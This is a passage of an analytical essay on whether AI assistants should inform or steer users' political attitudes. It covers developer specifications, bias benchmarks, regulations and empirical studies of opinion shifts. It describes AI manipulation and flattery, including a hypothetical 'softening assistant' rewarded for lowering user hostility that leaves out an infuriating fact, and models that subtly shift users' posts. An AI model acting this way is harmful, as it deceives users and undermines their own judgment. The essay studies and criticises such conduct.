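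Claude may still influence people through evidence, sound arguments and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. It must not create false impressions through selective emphasis or exploit psychological weaknesses. Anthropic's rule of thumb for manipulation is that something is probably wrong if Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, or expects the person would be upset to find out. The softening assistant would often fail this test, since some users would be upset to learn why its wording was always so gentle.

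On political topics, Anthropic wants Claude by default to give balanced information, use neutral terms, avoid unsolicited opinions and make the best case for most viewpoints when asked. Companies that build on Claude can change these defaults, for instance to have Claude write one-sided material for debate practice.

Anthropic hopes AI will help people be "smarter and saner" and reflect in ways they would endorse. This aim is close to openness to reasons and much less controlling than aiming for warmth or moderation. But a strict advocate of informing would have to object if Anthropic trained Claude on a measure of how reflective its users became.

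Companies also have interests unrelated to left-right politics. The University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* includes an article in which critics ask how Claude's expected loyalty to Anthropic might affect its answers to researchers who examine the company critically, or to users who want to compare it with competitors.

### What developers have measured

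These documents describe how developers want their models to behave, which may differ from how the models actually behave. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it usually writes the spec for behaviour up to three months ahead. Training can lag behind a new rule or accidentally teach the opposite, and it can't cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently elsewhere. OpenAI released a set of test scenarios with this explanation and reports broad improvement from older models to newer ones, though a small part of that improvement comes from judging older models by rules written after them.

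Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a more detailed test of political behaviour. The test uses pairs of prompts that make opposing requests on the same topic. For example, one prompt might ask for a persuasive essay in favour of an immigration policy, and the other for an essay against it. The test includes 1,350 pairs covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task, including essays, stories, jokes and analyses of evidence.

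An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded each pair of responses on whether they were even-handed, whether they acknowledged opposing views, and whether the model being tested refused to help. Even-handed responses gave both requests similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence, so three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, which Anthropic considers about equal. GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 66%. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, in 46% of its responses. Refusals ranged from almost none for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4.

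Anthropic used one of its own models to grade its models and its competitors' on even-handedness, so it had GPT-5 grade a sample too. The two graders agreed 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar test. The AI graders' agreement shows that they are consistent, but both could be making the same mistakes.

The Claude models also ran with a system prompt that asked for even-handedness, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro ran without one. Anthropic says such prompts can make an appreciable difference. The test covered mainly American politics, each trial was one response to one short prompt, and the scores apply to models from 2025.

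An assistant could score perfectly and still have an attitude target. The softening assistant could calm the policy's critics and its supporters with equal care, and a grader comparing the two drafts would find them even-handed. It might do especially well on acknowledging opposing views. Advocates of informing ask for equal treatment, but they also care about what the developer was trying to achieve. The test also doesn't measure effects on users, whose views can shift even when nobody aimed to shift them.

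### What the US government asks of vendors

President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* in July 2025. Under the order, federal agencies may buy only large language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality.

According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), truth-seeking means that models should be truthful and prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. Ideological neutrality means that developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's summary, *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025). The executive order acknowledges technical limitations and allows exceptions for national security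 systems.

Vendors' obligations depend on later guidance. According to Akin's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), the Office of Management and Budget had 120 days to issue guidance, and agencies then had 90 days to adopt procedures. The order covers only government purchases. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes the order's statement that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" how models work in the private marketplace, so a company could still sell the softening assistant to the public.

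The ban on intentionally encoded judgments resembles the informing position, since both concern a developer's purpose. But the ban applies to a model's output, not to changes in its users. A vendor could argue that the softening assistant complies with the ban because calming both parties favours neither. An agency could answer that preferring calm to anger is also an ideological judgment.

The order also favors one view of which biases matter most. It calls diversity, equity and inclusion one of the "most pervasive and destructive" ideologies that distort AI. Its supporters can say that a rule against bias should name the bias that prompted it. A critical commentary published by Brookings describes the order as the reverse of President Biden's approach, which stressed protecting people from discrimination by AI. A vendor that wants federal contracts has reason to look harder for the bias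 the order names than for others. If it sells the same model to the public, ordinary users will be affected too.

### Koralus on nudging and inquiry

In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, the philosopher Koralus (2025) gives a deeper argument against AI that steers, beginning with a dilemma. Modern life presents people with more choices than they can think through, so they may become ineffective if they refuse help from AI. But if they accept it, other people's priorities may decide where they end up, which he calls "autocomplete for life".

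Koralus thinks AI makes nudging dangerous, even though nudging seems to respect autonomy by helping people while leaving all their options open. A default pension plan affects one decision, but an assistant could nudge people in any area of life where they ask for its help. AI can also tailor nudges to each person, which Sunstein recommends because a nudge that helps people on average can harm some of them. Koralus replies that tailoring makes nudges hard to criticize in public. Everybody can see a warning label on a soft drink and argue about it, but people who receive different nudges have no shared experience to discuss. For example, two users of the softening assistant could compare their drafts without noticing that it had nudged them.

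He also worries about how societies learn. Every nudge depends on somebody's model of the world, and the world changes. Science and markets correct mistakes because many people try things for themselves and respond to the results. If millions of citizens learned about politics from an assistant with a fixed target for their anger, fewer might notice when a new policy deserved more anger than the last.

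Koralus also rejects the argument that nudges are unavoidable, comparing it to calling the unplanned streets of old cities "urban planning". He adds that researchers have to work hard to find framing effects, and he cites a study that, after correcting for publication bias, found no evidence that nudges work. This evidence weakens his own warning that AI nudging could become a "soft totalitarianism", because the warning depends on AI being much better at nudging than governments have been.

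His alternative starts from the fact that a question can change people's minds while leaving the new judgment their own. Suppose someone thinks that knowledge is justified true belief. A philosopher asks whether a person knows that it's noon if they read the time from a broken watch that happens to show noon. Most people say no, and many then give up the definition because of their own judgment about the case the philosopher raised.

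Koralus calls the goal of such questioning "erotetic equilibrium", from the Greek word for asking. People reach it when their judgments would survive an appropriate range of questions. That range doesn't include every possible question. Someone enjoying dinner with friends, for example, needn't ask whether they have even better friends eating elsewhere. Nudges can push people away from this equilibrium. In one of his examples, a hurried customer would choose fish and vegetables on reflection, but orders something else because a banner about popular dishes makes them afraid of missing out.

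Koralus wants an assistant to work like a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure students know the main views and face the main questions but doesn't try to convert them. Students may never learn what the tutor thinks. He also wants users to control their own assistants, to choose which communities' questions the assistants draw on, and to have enough privacy that they don't censor themselves while thinking. He doesn't test such an assistant, though a Stanford experiment has used Socratic dialogue.

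### Socratic questioning about the immigration post

Suppose the user who wants the angry post has an assistant of this kind. It writes the post as requested, then offers to test it with a few questions before the user posts it. If the user accepts, it might ask the following.

1. What makes the policy a disgrace: its aim, its likely effects, or the way it passed?
2. Which clause would have those effects?
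3. Which of the supporters' statements were lies, and how do you know that the people who made them knew they were false?
4. Would you object to the same policy if your own party had proposed it?
5. What could you learn that would change your mind?

On the second question, the user may look for the clause and find that it isn't in the policy. The assistant can then quote what is there, and the user may delete a paragraph from the post. On the third, the user may find that one official contradicted a report he had signed. The revised post would then drop the charge against all supporters and make a far more damaging one against that official. The user may also decline the questions and publish the original post.

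A developer following Koralus would accept any of these outcomes, but would find it harder to defend the question, "Can you think of a kind person who supports this policy?" The user didn't claim that supporters were unkind, so the question invites a warmer feeling toward them without testing anything in the post.

The assistant should question calm users as well as angry ones, because questioning only the angry ones would steer them. If a user describes how officials detained a neighbour and then asks for a post saying that the policy raises "some concerns", the assistant has as much reason to ask whether those words express what the user thinks as it would if the post were angry.

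Questions can also be intrusive, as Tsai's account of unrequested reasons suggests, but an assistant can avoid most of this problem by making a single offer that users can switch off.

### Is neutrality possible?

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no AI system can avoid favouring some political views. The ideal of neutrality itself affirms values such as tolerance and civility. The middle of the political spectrum is also a position, and staying silent favours whichever side is already stronger. Nobody can fully verify neutrality, because consequences are uncertain and intentions are hard to discern. Bias also enters through training data and the people who shape a model's behaviour. Even a model that was neutral on average could be biased in a particular response.

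They still think developers should try to be neutral, because neutrality comes in degrees. They propose eight ways to approximate it and judge each by its utility, safety, clarity, fairness and respect for user agency. The table applies their proposals to a user's question about whether the immigration policy should pass.

| Where it applies | Approximation | What would happen | What it lacks, according to Fisher and colleagues |
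|---|---|---|---|
| One response | Refusal | The assistant declines to answer | Utility, user agency |
| One response | Avoidance | It describes the policy without answering | Clarity, user agency |
| One response | Reasonable pluralism | It presents all the reasonable views | Safety, clarity |
| One response | Output transparency | It answers and labels the bias in its answer | Safety, fairness |
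| One system | Uniform neutrality | It gives similar answers whatever it knows about the user | User agency |
| One system | Reflective neutrality | The user gets a model that shares their bias | Safety, fairness |
| One system | System transparency | The user gets a model with a disclosed bias | Safety, fairness |
| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | Different assistants give different answers | Safety, clarity |

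The informing assistant mostly practises reasonable pluralism, and it has the problems Fisher and colleagues identify. Someone must decide which views are reasonable, answers can become long, and equal space can make a weak claim look as credible as a strong one. Avoiding the question can also mislead users. If a user asks how much of a budget should go to schools and the assistant gives only the current share, the user may take that figure as a recommendation.

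These arguments refute any developer's claim that its assistant is perfectly neutral. They are weaker against the informing position, because a developer can admit that every answer favours something and still not choose a direction for its users' attitudes. Outsiders could also check whether a developer has chosen such a direction more easily than they could check whether its assistant is neutral. An auditor can't observe a developer's intentions directly, but could inspect its training objectives, system prompts and internal tests for a measure of users' hostility or warmth.

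A developer that aims only to inform users still relies on some political values, such as giving opponents a fair hearing. It applies these values to the assistant's conduct and leaves users free to reject them.

### Leaving users to flattery

If an assistant won't try to change anyone's mind, a user who is wrong may keep hearing that they are right. In OpenAI's flat-Earth example, the assistant gives the facts once, then politely drops the matter when the user objects. A user who wrongly insisted that the immigration policy abolished asylum could take the same reply as permission to publish the claim.

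Anthropic has had a similar problem with its own wording. Its 2025 post includes a trait it had trained Claude on, which defines Claude's role as "to inform, not to guide personal development or challenge existing beliefs". In the constitution, by contrast, Anthropic wants Claude to tell people things they may not want to hear and to avoid "empty validation". It also counts deliberately vague answers meant to placate people as dishonest. An assistant could hardly follow both instructions with a user who is sure of something false.

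Advocates of informing should prefer the constitution's version. A developer can require the assistant to correct a false claim without requiring the user to accept the correction. In the asylum case, the assistant would quote the clause, say plainly that the draft is wrong, and stand by that if the user objected. It wouldn't count the conversation as a failure if the user left unconvinced, or keep returning to the subject until they gave in.

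This works less well for judgments that no clause can settle, such as whether the policy is a disgrace. The assistant can give the best arguments on the other side, but a user who doesn't ask may never hear them. The informing assistant's short note and its offer of questions both help.

An assistant trained on users' ratings can learn to flatter users by agreeing with them, even if its developer doesn't aim at any particular attitudes. A developer who wants to inform users therefore has to test for flattery and correct it, even if users like the assistant less afterwards.

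### Steering by asking questions

An assistant could lead users to a conclusion by asking the right questions in the right order, as a lawyer can lead a witness. Leading questions may even be harder to resist than statements, because their claims are implied rather than stated. A user asked "Why do so many decent people support this policy?" has to challenge the premise that many decent people do, or else answer as if it were true.

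Koralus admits that people can phrase emotionally manipulative rhetoric as questions, and that a sophist can look much like a philosopher. His safeguard is that the questioner must also be seeking the truth. But users can't easily tell whether an assistant is seeking the truth, and a developer who wanted calmer citizens might sincerely believe that the assistant's questions led to it.

Koralus's own example of a tutor shows how difficult this is. The tutor's opinions influence which questions come up, since the tutor at least makes sure that students face the ones the tutor's own view answers best. Students remain free to answer differently, but someone else has chosen the questions. Koralus would let users decide which communities supply the questions, and many assistants and sets of questions would compete for users. That would weaken any one developer's influence, but a partisan could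 choose a community whose questions never embarrass their own party.

Outsiders could still look for steering by adapting Anthropic's method of paired prompts. They could submit equally angry posts for and against the immigration policy and compare the assistant's questions. If the assistant asked only one side to justify its anger, it would be favouring the other. They would also need to submit angry and mild versions of the same post, because an assistant that calmed both sides equally would show no difference in the first comparison.

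## Where balanced information ends and attitude engineering begins

Those who want AI assistants to inform users rather than steer them need to distinguish giving balanced information from trying to change attitudes. Accurate answers can change people's views even when nobody intends them to, so the distinction can't depend on whether an answer changes attitudes.

### Accurate answers that move opinions

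Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, tested this with two episodes of American history. One was the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for several days. The other was a 1968 student campaign for courses on the histories and cultures of students of colour. The researchers gave 1,912 people summaries of both events, then asked their opinions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate.

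Some participants read Wikipedia's summaries. The others read summaries by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which wrote either in its default way, as "a historian and teacher", or with a liberal or conservative framing that the researchers induced. All the AI summaries were factually accurate.

| Summary | Average opinion afterwards (1 = extremely conservative, 5 = extremely liberal) | Difference from Wikipedia, in standard deviations |
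|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The default summaries had a small effect, which the researchers detected across all readers but not among liberals, moderates or conservatives separately. The experiment covered only two events and one model, and it can't show which text was neutral, since Wikipedia's editors also choose what to emphasise. But it does show that two accurate accounts of the same event can leave readers with different opinions.

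Assistants can also change what users say to one another. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, a study led by the Oxford Internet Institute, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics. They told the models to preserve each writer's voice and meaning. Software then scored every text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) by comparing it with texts whose stance was known.

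The models often shifted the writer's opinion anyway. When Google's Gemma 3 improved posts on topics such as abortion, feminism and climate change, it moved them toward approval on every topic except atheism. The researchers counted only posts that stayed on the writer's side, so a typical change made a post against feminism milder or a post for it stronger. The opinions models gave when asked were a poor predictor of these shifts, with only a moderate correlation (0.41). On atheism, the models expressed favourable views but tended to make posts less favourable.

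Small shifts may add up as people respond to each other's edited posts. In the researchers' mathematical model, everyone repeatedly averages their original opinion with the opinions they see. Suppose everyone gives their original opinion the same weight, s, and has the same total influence on others. The AI changes each expressed opinion x to mx + (1 − m)c, where c is the opinion it pulls toward and m is the weight it leaves on x. If the population's average opinion starts at a, a single round of editing moves it by (1 − m)(c − a). In the long run, the average moves by

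(1 − s) ÷ [s + (1 − s)(1 − m)] × (1 − m)(c − a).

With a = 0.4, c = 0.8 and m = 0.9, a single round of editing moves the average by 0.04. If s is 0.3, the long-run shift is about 0.076, nearly twice as large. In simulations on a real Twitter network where 60% of users let Gemma edit their posts about abortion, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the single-round shift. No people read the edited posts, so nobody has yet observed this amplification in a real population.

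Neither study shows that a developer intended these effects. If any effect on opinion counted as attitude engineering, no assistant could merely inform people. Six other tests could separate informing from attitude engineering, but each misclassifies some cases.

### Does an attitude target enter training?

The target test asks whether anyone used a measure of users' attitudes, with a preferred direction, to choose between replies, prompts or versions of the assistant. A developer can build such a preference into the reward, the score that replies earn in training:

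R = helpfulness + λ × (fall in hostility)

The fall in hostility is how many points test users' hostility toward the policy's supporters drops after they read a reply. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much that drop counts. If λ is 0, the developer rewards only helpfulness.

Suppose that before publishing the angry immigration post, the user asks what the policy does and whether its supporters really lied. The model could give either of two replies, and every sentence in both is true.

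> **Reply A:** The policy lets officials hold asylum seekers for up to 90 days without a hearing. Its sponsors say it will shorten the wait for a decision, and the government estimates a drop from 18 months to 12. Critics say people in detention struggle to find lawyers. One sponsor signed a report that gave the limit as 90 days, then told voters it was 30. I found no similar evidence about other supporters.

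> **Reply B:** The policy aims to shorten the wait for an asylum decision, which the government estimates will drop from 18 months to 12. Officials must give everyone they detain a hearing within 90 days. In a recent survey, most of the policy's supporters said they wanted people with valid claims to get an answer sooner. Some of them volunteer with refugee charities. I found no evidence that most supporters lied.

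Reply B presents the 90-day limit on detention as a guarantee of a hearing. It leaves out the critics and the sponsor's false statement, although the user asked about lying. The developer might score the replies as follows.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Fall in hostility | R if λ = 0 | R if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | −1 | 8 | 7.5 |
| B | 7 | 3 | 7 | 8.5 |

Reply A gets the higher reward when λ is 0, and Reply B does whenever λ is above 0.25. The developer never has to tell the model to hide the sponsor's statement, because replies that leave it out get a higher reward. A user who saw only Reply B couldn't tell whether the developer had set a target or the model had given a poor answer, but someone with access to the developer's records could.

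A real developer might not get a reply as accurate as B. According to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), more persuasive models tended to give less accurate information. The study was about political persuasion, so its findings may not apply to reducing hostility. But it gives developers a reason to check whether raising λ makes their assistant less truthful.

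The target test misses unintended influence, such as the effect of GPT-4o's default summaries. It can also miss raters' preference for gentle replies, which may affect the helpfulness score even when λ is 0.

### Does the influence work through reasons?

Influence works through reasons if it changes people's attitudes by giving them something that bears on whether those attitudes are right. A user who stops calling every supporter a liar after reading Reply A has responded to a reason, but a user who calms down because the assistant praised their writing has not. Such flattery would therefore fail the reasons test, although it passed the target test because nobody had planned it.

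However, Reply B passes the reasons test. The fact that most supporters want faster decisions for asylum seekers is a reason to think better of them, and none of B's sentences relies on flattery or pressure. The problem is which reasons the model selected. Noggle's account, on which manipulation leads people into mistakes, would fit this case better.

The test is also too strict about presentation. Short paragraphs may make a reader more willing to accept an argument even though they add no reason to believe its conclusion, and hardly anyone would call that attitude engineering.

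### Does the assistant withhold relevant evidence?

Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, explains how someone can manipulate a person with true statements and sound arguments. In his example, Anna and Bob are discussing abortion. Anna is strongly pro-choice and knows some facts about fetal development that she expects would lead Bob to the wrong conclusion, so she deliberately doesn't mention them. Breakey calls this "rational manipulation" and says it occurs when five conditions hold:

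1. One person aims to persuade another of a claim.
2. The persuader believes that the claim is true and justified.
3. The persuader knows something true that the other person might take as important evidence against the claim.
4. The persuader deliberately leaves it out, for fear that it would mislead.
5. The other person has no compelling reason to expect the omission.

Breakey thinks Anna wrongs Bob in three ways. Bob agreed to a discussion, but not to her secretly filtering the evidence. She substitutes her reasoning for his instead of letting him assess the facts. And she takes over his choice about what to learn and believe, which he is entitled to make even if she reasons better than he does.

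Bob's new belief is also fragile, because he may come across the missing facts later and stop trusting Anna. The user who reads Reply B could likewise learn about the sponsor from a newspaper, become angry again and stop trusting the assistant.

The fifth condition explains why some omissions are acceptable. People expect salespeople and politicians to present only their own side, and jurors know that courts exclude some evidence. Users of a debate-practice tool would also expect one-sided arguments, but someone who asks an ordinary assistant a factual question would not. Breakey also excuses persuaders who leave something out for lack of space. That excuse doesn't apply to Reply B, because it includes supporters' charity work, which the user didn't ask about.

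These conditions describe a person who knows the evidence and decides to suppress it. Reply B's developer may never have heard of the sponsor, and it's unclear whether a model decides anything in this sense. A more practical version of the test would have an auditor list the facts relevant to many political questions in advance, then check whether the assistant omits the infuriating ones more often than the soothing ones.

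The test works well for Reply B but can miss framing, because Breakey doesn't count emphasising other evidence as rational manipulation. A third reply could report the sponsor's false statement clearly but begin with the charities and describe the limit on detention as a guarantee. It would withhold nothing important but could leave the user calmer than Reply A would.

### Do users on the other side get equal treatment?

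Tsirtsis and colleagues tested the even-handedness of "Explain this post", a feature on X that uses the AI model Grok to add context to posts. They recreated the feature from X's published instructions, ran it five times on each of 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts, and had another AI model classify the resulting 1,170 claims.

For pro-choice posts, 35% of Grok's claims supported the post's stance and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, most claims supported the post's stance and only 4% opposed it. The researchers estimated that Grok's claims supported pro-life posts 24 percentage points more often than pro-choice posts, with a 95% credible interval from 9 to 38.

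They then removed X's four content guidelines one at a time. The bias depended mainly on the guideline for Grok to provide truthful insights and challenge mainstream narratives. When they removed it, they found no statistically significant bias.

The equal-treatment test therefore found a bias without anyone having to know what X intended. But accurate context needn't support both sides equally often. If one side's posts contained more false claims, an honest assistant would contradict that side more. The researchers balanced their posts by stance, so differences in accuracy might explain part of the gap, though they wouldn't explain why the gap depended so heavily on one guideline.

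Like Anthropic's paired prompts, the test does not detect an assistant that steers both sides equally, such as one that also answers the policy's angry supporters in the style of Reply B.

### Would the influence survive publicity?

In *The Ethics of Nudge* (2009), the philosopher Luc Bovens held that a watchful person should be able, at least in principle, to notice each nudge as it happens. He thought it wasn't enough for an authority to announce that it uses a certain kind of nudge. By this standard, a developer that says on its website that its assistant encourages tolerance hasn't been open enough if users can't tell when the assistant is doing so.

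Breakey proposes a similar "sunlight test". Rational manipulation fails it because it can't work if the other person understands and consents to it. If Reply B ended with "I left out one sponsor's false statement because people who read about it get angrier," the user would ask what the sponsor had said, and the calming effect would probably disappear. The assistant could explain how it chose the facts in Reply A without weakening the reply. The publicity test separates the two replies even though both contain only true statements.

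But an influence can "survive" publicity either by continuing to work or by remaining acceptable to users. An assistant could announce in every conversation that it was trying to make users like their opponents, and succeed even with people who objected and had no way to turn it off. Its influence would survive only in the first sense. To find out whether an influence is acceptable to users, a developer has to ask them, and they may disagree.

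Harmless influence can also fail the test. An assistant might begin with small talk to relax a user who is nervous about a job interview, and announcing that purpose could spoil the effect.

### Does the process resemble fair deliberation?

People who disagree about a policy may agree on a fair way to reconsider it. One candidate is a deliberative poll, in which a random sample of citizens answers a set of questions, studies balanced materials, discusses the issues and then answers the same questions again. James Fishkin, the political scientist who developed the method, wanted to find out what the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue properly.

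Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, use these polls to evaluate AI's influence. If talking to an assistant moves people's views in the same directions as deliberation did, they take that as preliminary evidence that the influence is good. Their method doesn't require anyone to decide in advance which views are right.

The researchers chose 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. The proposals concerned taxes, benefits, voting, energy and how AI chatbots should behave. They recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each person one of 12 topics and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1.

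About three-quarters of participants discussed their topic with the model, in conversations that lasted ten minutes on average. The researchers encouraged them to treat it as a discussion partner, and instructed the model only not to reveal its name or maker. The remaining participants, the control group, answered the same policy questions but talked to the model about travel.

About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Their answers on the political proposals moved by an average of 0.94 points in either direction on a 0–10 scale. Across the proposals, the average shifts were positively correlated with those in the deliberative polls, for both political issues (p = 0.02) and chatbot behaviour (p = 0.01). The six models had similar effects.

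In the control group, the researchers found no evidence of such a correlation (p = 0.46 and p = 0.26). That makes it less likely that participants changed their minds just because they had answered the questions or used a chatbot. Chatbot use was a concern because half the topics were about chatbots. But the control group was about a third as large as the other group, so a weak correlation would have been harder to detect.

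The conversations didn't reproduce the polls' effect on issue polarization. Participants' opinions became less spread out in the polls, where the standard deviation fell by 0.13. After the AI conversations, the standard deviation rose by 0.11 for political issues and 0.10 for chatbot behaviour. This rise was statistically significant, but the difference from the control group wasn't (p = 0.07), so the conversations may not have caused it.

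The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls. After the AI conversations, it was 0.03 points wider, a change too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison. None of these results show whether participants came to like their opponents more.

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear more than human opponents would have, but they didn't test this explanation. They also acknowledge several limits. Experts still have to choose a deliberative poll's "balanced" materials, the ideal comes from Western liberal democracy, and all the data came from Americans. Conversations with AI may move people in the same direction as deliberation for quite different reasons. An assistant may also sometimes influence people better than a poll would, for instance by giving them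 a relevant fact that points the other way.

The deliberation test could detect an assistant that pushed users toward one party's position on every proposal, because its effects would probably differ from those of the polls. The test would mislead if a developer trained an assistant to match the poll results. The assistant would pass, but the developer would have chosen a target for users' attitudes based on a discussion that the assistant's users never joined. Hewitt and colleagues say developers shouldn't use their benchmark this way.

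They also left out immigration, because the relevant information had changed since the last poll on it. Their benchmark therefore has nothing to compare with the user's reaction to Reply A or Reply B. Even if it did, a good match on average wouldn't show that the assistant had treated this user fairly.

### Do chatbots pull people toward the centre?

A March 2026 Financial Times analysis by the data journalist John Burn-Murdoch suggests that popular chatbots moderate people's views. According to an extract in beSpacific's *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, he found that Grok guided conversations toward the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek guided them toward the centre-left, but all of them moved hardliners on both sides away from extreme positions.

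But these users were simulated. According to Hvylya's *Grok Nudges Right, GPT Nudges Left*, each chatbot discussed 61 topics from a large American survey with them. Half had personas based on real Americans' beliefs, and the other half had no political background.

James Rosen-Birch, writing in UnHerd (2026), criticises the way Burn-Murdoch estimated how much users' opinions changed. As Rosen-Birch describes it, the new opinion was a weighted average of the user's original position (80%) and the chatbot's answer (20%). Suppose a chatbot gives every user an answer of 6 on a scale from 0 to 10. A user who started at 0 moves to 1.2, and a user who started at 10 moves to 9.2, so the gap between them shrinks from 10 points to 8. It would shrink just as much if the chatbot gave both users the same extreme answer.

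If this description is right, the analysis is evidence about where chatbots' answers fall, but it assumes rather than measures how much those answers change people's minds. Rosen-Birch also says Burn-Murdoch ignored chatbots' tendency to agree with users. That criticism seems less fair, because Burn-Murdoch reports that the pattern remained after he accounted for this tendency.

DeliberationBench is stronger evidence about changes in opinion because it measured them in real people, and it found no fall in issue polarization. Both findings could still be correct, since chatbots may give fairly moderate answers without bringing their users' opinions closer together.

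An assistant may pull users toward the centre without its developer having planned it. This would become steering if the developer rejected a new version because it moderated users less, even if λ was 0 throughout training. Outsiders can therefore check an assistant's replies for omissions and unequal treatment, and the developer's response to what they find may show whether the developer is steering users.

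### What the EU AI Act prohibits

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits some uses of AI outright. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* dates the application of these bans to 2 February 2025. One of them covers "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", in the wording that Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* quotes. As DLA Piper (2025) summarises the ban, it applies if an AI system:

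- uses such a technique;
- has the aim or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour of a person or group;
- does this by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make one they otherwise wouldn't have made; and
- is reasonably likely to cause them or someone else significant harm.

Unlike the target test, the ban doesn't depend on the developer's aim. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that lawmakers extended the original proposal to systems that distort behaviour without anyone intending it.

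Mild civic steering probably still falls outside the ban. A regulator could argue that Reply B is deceptive, since it hides something the user asked about. But Article 5 concerns behaviour, so a warmer feeling toward the policy's supporters wouldn't be enough alone. Publishing a milder post is behaviour, but the regulator would have to connect it to the technique. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) reports that the Commission expects a plausible or reasonably likely causal link.

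Significant harm would be the hardest condition to meet. The Commission's non-binding guidelines give examples of systems unlikely to cause it. According to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, these include systems that use subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking and music recommenders that avoid depressing songs. The softening assistant resembles these systems because it quietly moves people toward something its developer thinks is good for them.

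Opponents of steering could reply that the ban also covers harm to other people, such as those who suffer when a bad policy lasts longer because its critics have calmed down. But a regulator would struggle to trace that harm to an assistant's wording through so many separate decisions. The case would be much stronger if the assistant hid an appeal deadline to calm an asylum seeker, who then missed it.

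Other EU rules may not fill this gap. Tsirtsis and colleagues note that the AI Act's high-risk category includes systems intended to influence elections or voting behaviour, but an assistant meant only to reduce hostility wouldn't obviously qualify. The Act's duty to disclose AI-generated text mainly covers text that informs the public on matters of public interest, so it would rarely apply to a private conversation. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce risks to civic discourse, but Tsirtsis and colleagues think it also gives people too little protection against AI that biases what they write and read.

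## Whether depolarizing conversations work through reasons

The manipulation objection to steering depends on why a conversation leaves users less hostile or less extreme. The objection is much weaker if they change because the assistant has given them good reasons, but it stands, even when the result is good, if they change because the assistant is pleasant, flatters them or wears them down.

Researchers can't directly observe whether a reason changed someone's attitude, so they have to infer it from comparisons. They can change the tone of an argument, present the same arguments without a conversation, or ask people to supply the arguments themselves. Reasons may play a different role in reducing issue polarization than in reducing affective polarization, because a good argument for a policy isn't necessarily a reason to like the people who support it.

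### Changing the tone

Hruschka and Appel, in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether a chatbot's manners matter when it argues with people. They ran two preregistered online experiments in early 2025, one with 508 American partisans and one with a broader sample of 527 Americans. Participants gave their positions on Ukraine, the budget deficit, gun regulation and energy, then wrote a few sentences defending their most extreme view. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini replied to this defense. Participants knew they were talking to an AI and had to send it at least six messages.

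The researchers told three bots to argue against the participant's view in different ways. The unreceptive bot avoided phrases that signal openness. The receptive bot hedged, acknowledged the participant's points and avoided flat contradiction. The listening bot did the same and ended its messages with active listening, mainly questions. A control group had a pleasant chat about firefighters. The second experiment left out the bot that was receptive but asked no questions.

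The table shows the listening bot's combined effects, measured in standard deviations right after the chat. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Outcome | Listening bot compared with firefighter chat | Listening bot compared with unreceptive bot |
|---|---|---|
| Less extreme position on the issue | 0.27 | No significant difference |
| Warmer feelings toward someone who disagrees | 0.23 | 0.55 |
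| More favourable description of that person | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The unreceptive bot moderated people's positions about as much as the listening bot did (0.28 compared with the firefighter chat). This suggests that the arguments, rather than the bots' manners, changed people's positions, but the evidence is fairly weak. The first experiment alone found no significant differences in positions, and there was no follow-up. The bots also composed their own arguments, so the polite and blunt ones may have made different points. No bot gave deliberately weak arguments, so people may simply have retreated from extreme answers because something kept contradicting them.

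The chatbot's courtesy clearly affected how participants felt about people who favour stricter gun laws. This is a problem for defenders of steering, because the chatbot was courteous only on the researchers' instructions, and its courtesy is no evidence that those people are kind or open-minded. If participants warmed to them because a machine had been nice, the influence bypassed the participants' reasoning.

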